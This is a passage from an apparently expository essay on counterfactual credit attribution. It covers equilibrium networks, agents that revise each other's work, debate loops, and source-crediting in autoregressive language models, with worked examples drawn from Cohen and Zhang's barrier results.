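Here z is the list of the units' values, γ contains the weights between units, θ contains the weights on the input, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* (2021) analyses a linear version, in which the output is the limit of an infinite stack of identical layers.

Suppose we overwrite one unit during a single iteration of such a network and then let it continue. If the network always converges to the same point, it will return there, and we will measure no effect, however important the unit is. If we overwrite the unit in every iteration, the other units settle at a new point, and we measure its full effect. A researcher used to ordinary networks, where each layer runs once, could easily overwrite the unit in only one iteration and conclude that it was irrelevant.

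An ordinary network gives an output after any ablation, but an equilibrium network may not have a well-defined one. The 2022 paper raises the question of whether the equilibrium network's defining equation has a unique solution. Even if the intact network's equation has one, the equation for the units left after an ablation may not. A solver that stops after a fixed number of iterations will still return a number, so we should check that the values have stopped changing before we treat the difference in output as credit.

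We can use the gradient to measure the effect of small changes. In a network with one linear unit, z = 0.5z + input, raising the input by d raises z by d/(1 − 0.5) = 2d. With the feedback held fixed, z would rise by only d. McCallum and colleagues explain that the usual gradients for these models are approximate and often make training unstable. Their reversible design computes exact gradients with far fewer evaluations of the layer, and outperformed comparable models at language modelling and image classification. Those results are about how well the networks learn, and even exact gradients don't measure the effect of removing a unit.

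### Agents that revise each other's work

Suppose a writer and an editor pass a report back and forth for three rounds. The writer gives the wrong date for the opening of a bridge, and the editor never changes dates. How much each of the writer's drafts contributed to the error depends on what the writer does when it finds a different date in the text.

| Draft that we correct | Writer always puts its own date back | Writer keeps whatever date it finds |
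|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | still wrong | right |
| Round 2 only | still wrong | right |
| Round 3 only | right | right |
| Every round | right | right |

If the writer repeats its wrong date in every draft, correcting a draft changes the result only if that draft is the last. With a fourth round, correcting the third draft would no longer help. The writer causes the error however many rounds there are, but we can see this only by changing what it does in every round. Logs are usually replayed by correcting one message and rerunning from there, which measures the contribution of a draft rather than of an agent.

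*CANTANTE* (2026) changes an agent's settings for a whole run, so comparing runs includes the effects of all the agent's turns. A language model compares several runs of the same task with different settings and gives every agent in each run a score between −1 and 1. The score is the model's judgement of what the differences meant, not a measured effect. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) calculates credit from reruns. It replays everything the agents do to obtain, pass on and use information, once with a request for the information and once without, and weighs the request's benefits against its drawbacks.

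When a method keeps the other agents "fixed", their replies may still change. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the term for a pair of agents in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward they earn together minus the reward the Solver earns alone, when it writes a new answer without seeing the reasoning. The Solver's policy stays fixed but its words can change, so this is a foretracking counterfactual. In our loop, it corresponds to keeping y's equation and letting its value change. When agents answer each other repeatedly, this is usually a better choice than inserting their old replies.

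Debate is a loop in which each agent's answer depends partly on the others' answers. *MADIAVE* (2025) has agents debate properties that a product's description only implies. An agent may lose confidence when another challenges it, and then change its answer or try to persuade the other. According to the paper, the agents should converge over several rounds, but their consensus may be wrong.

An extreme case shows why we can learn little about credit from agreement. Suppose two debaters each adopt whatever the other last said. Their equations are x = y and y = x, so any shared answer is a solution. If they take turns, both end up with the first speaker's answer. If they speak simultaneously and start with different answers, they swap answers forever. Credit therefore depends on the order of speaking, which the equations don't include. When each debater also gives some weight to its own evidence,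 the loop can settle on an answer that depends on what both know.

### Text generation as a loop

A language model writes one token at a time and adds each one to the text it uses to predict the next. A source that affects an early token can therefore influence everything that follows.

Suppose a model looks up who designed a bridge, and a retrieved document leads it to write "Gustave". The next token, "Eiffel", would now be likely even without the document. If we remove the document but keep the text written so far, the document gets little credit for "Eiffel". If we remove it before the model starts writing, the model may name somebody else. The first test is a non-foretracking counterfactual, because it keeps "Gustave", which the document helped to produce.

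Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, ask whether a model could credit its sources reliably by doing so token by token. They consider documents the model consults while answering, such as search results or examples in its prompt, not its training data. For each answer, the model either credits a document or doesn't, without dividing credit into shares.

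They use a standard that Livni, Moran, Nissim and Pabbaraju proposed in 2024. Unless the model always credits a document, the answers it gives without crediting that document must be distributed almost as they would be if the document had been absent. "Almost" has an exact meaning. For any set of answers, if P is its probability in one case and Q its probability in the other, then

P ≤ e^ε × Q + δ

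and the same must hold with P and Q exchanged. If ε and δ are both 0, the distributions must be identical. Crediting every document every time would meet the standard trivially, so a useful model must also give credit sparingly.

### Correct credit for every token can fail for the text

Cohen and Zhang prove that a model can meet the standard perfectly at every token and still violate it for the whole text. Their example has one document and two tokens, a and b. The first token is a with probability p and b otherwise, whether or not the document is present, and the model gives no credit for it. After that:

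- If the first token was a, the document's presence leads the model to write a second a half of the time, with credit, and b the other half, without credit. If the document is absent, it always writes b.
- If the first token was b, the model always writes a. It credits the document whenever the document is present.

Each step passes the test. After an a, the uncredited continuation is always b, which is also what the model writes without the document. After a b, the model always gives credit, so the standard requires nothing more. But with p = 0.1, the complete texts come out like this:

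| Text | Probability with the document | Credit to the document? | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 5% | yes | 0% |
| ab | 5% | no | 10% |
| ba | 90% | yes | 90% |

Every uncredited text is ab when the document is present, but only 10% of texts are ab without it. We can make this mismatch as large as we like by choosing a smaller p, so no weaker version of the standard (with δ below 1) is safe either.

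The problem comes from backtracking reasoning, which infers from the absence of credit that the model's first token must have been *a*. But removing the document has no effect on the first token.

The example is somewhat artificial, because after a b the model credits a document that made no difference. If it gave no credit there, ab would make up about 5.3% of the uncredited texts, compared with 10% of texts without the document. The distributions would still differ, but by at most a factor of 2 for any value of p. But the standard for single tokens permits the unnecessary credit, so it can't rule out the larger failure.

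Cohen and Zhang also prove a general lower bound. Take any text that the model might write without crediting the document. If ε is the tolerance that the model meets at each token, then the tolerance ε′ for the whole text satisfies

ε′ ≥ ln(N / T) − length × ε

N is the product of the probabilities that the model gives no credit at each token of that text. T is the probability that it gives no credit anywhere in a complete text. In the example, N is 0.5, T is 0.05 and ε is 0, so ε′ is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The bound rises as ε falls, but Cohen and Zhang caution against concluding that better credit for single tokens makes the whole text worse, because changing ε usually changes N and T too.

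### Adding credit to an existing model

Another approach is to take a model that gives no credit and add credit to its finished answers, without changing how often it writes each text. Cohen and Zhang show that in the worst case this is infeasible for a method that can only sample the model's next token or look up a token's probability. If δ = 0, the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the text, even if the method only has to come within some margin, smaller than 50 percentage points, of the lowest possible probability of giving credit.

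The proof uses a model that writes random bits and contains a secret string. The document affects only the final bit, and only when all the bits before it match the secret string. Finding a 30-bit string by querying the model could take about a billion attempts. A fast method that added the right credit would let us work out the string one bit at a time, because, given the beginning of a text, it must credit the document often if that beginning matches the secret string and never if it doesn't. Such a method would therefore solve a problem that has no fast solution.

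The same construction gives a reason to doubt the standard itself. Suppose the secret string is 10 and the model writes three bits. Without the document, each of the eight texts has a probability of 12.5%. With it, the probability of 101 rises to 22.5% and that of 100 falls to 2.5%. If ε = 0, the uncredited texts must be spread evenly over all eight possibilities, as they would be without the document. Since 100 occurs only 2.5% of the time, each text can appear uncredited at most 2.5% of the time, or 20% in total. The model must credit the document in the other 80% of its answers, although the document changed the probability of only two texts.

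As the secret string gets longer, the required credit stays at 80%, but the document's effect on the distribution of texts shrinks toward zero. Cohen and Zhang therefore question whether this is a good definition of credit. They leave open whether a positive δ would solve the problem by allowing the model to ignore very rare texts. Their result on queries assumes the model is a black box. Someone who can look inside the model in their proof and read the secret string can calculate the right credit immediately.
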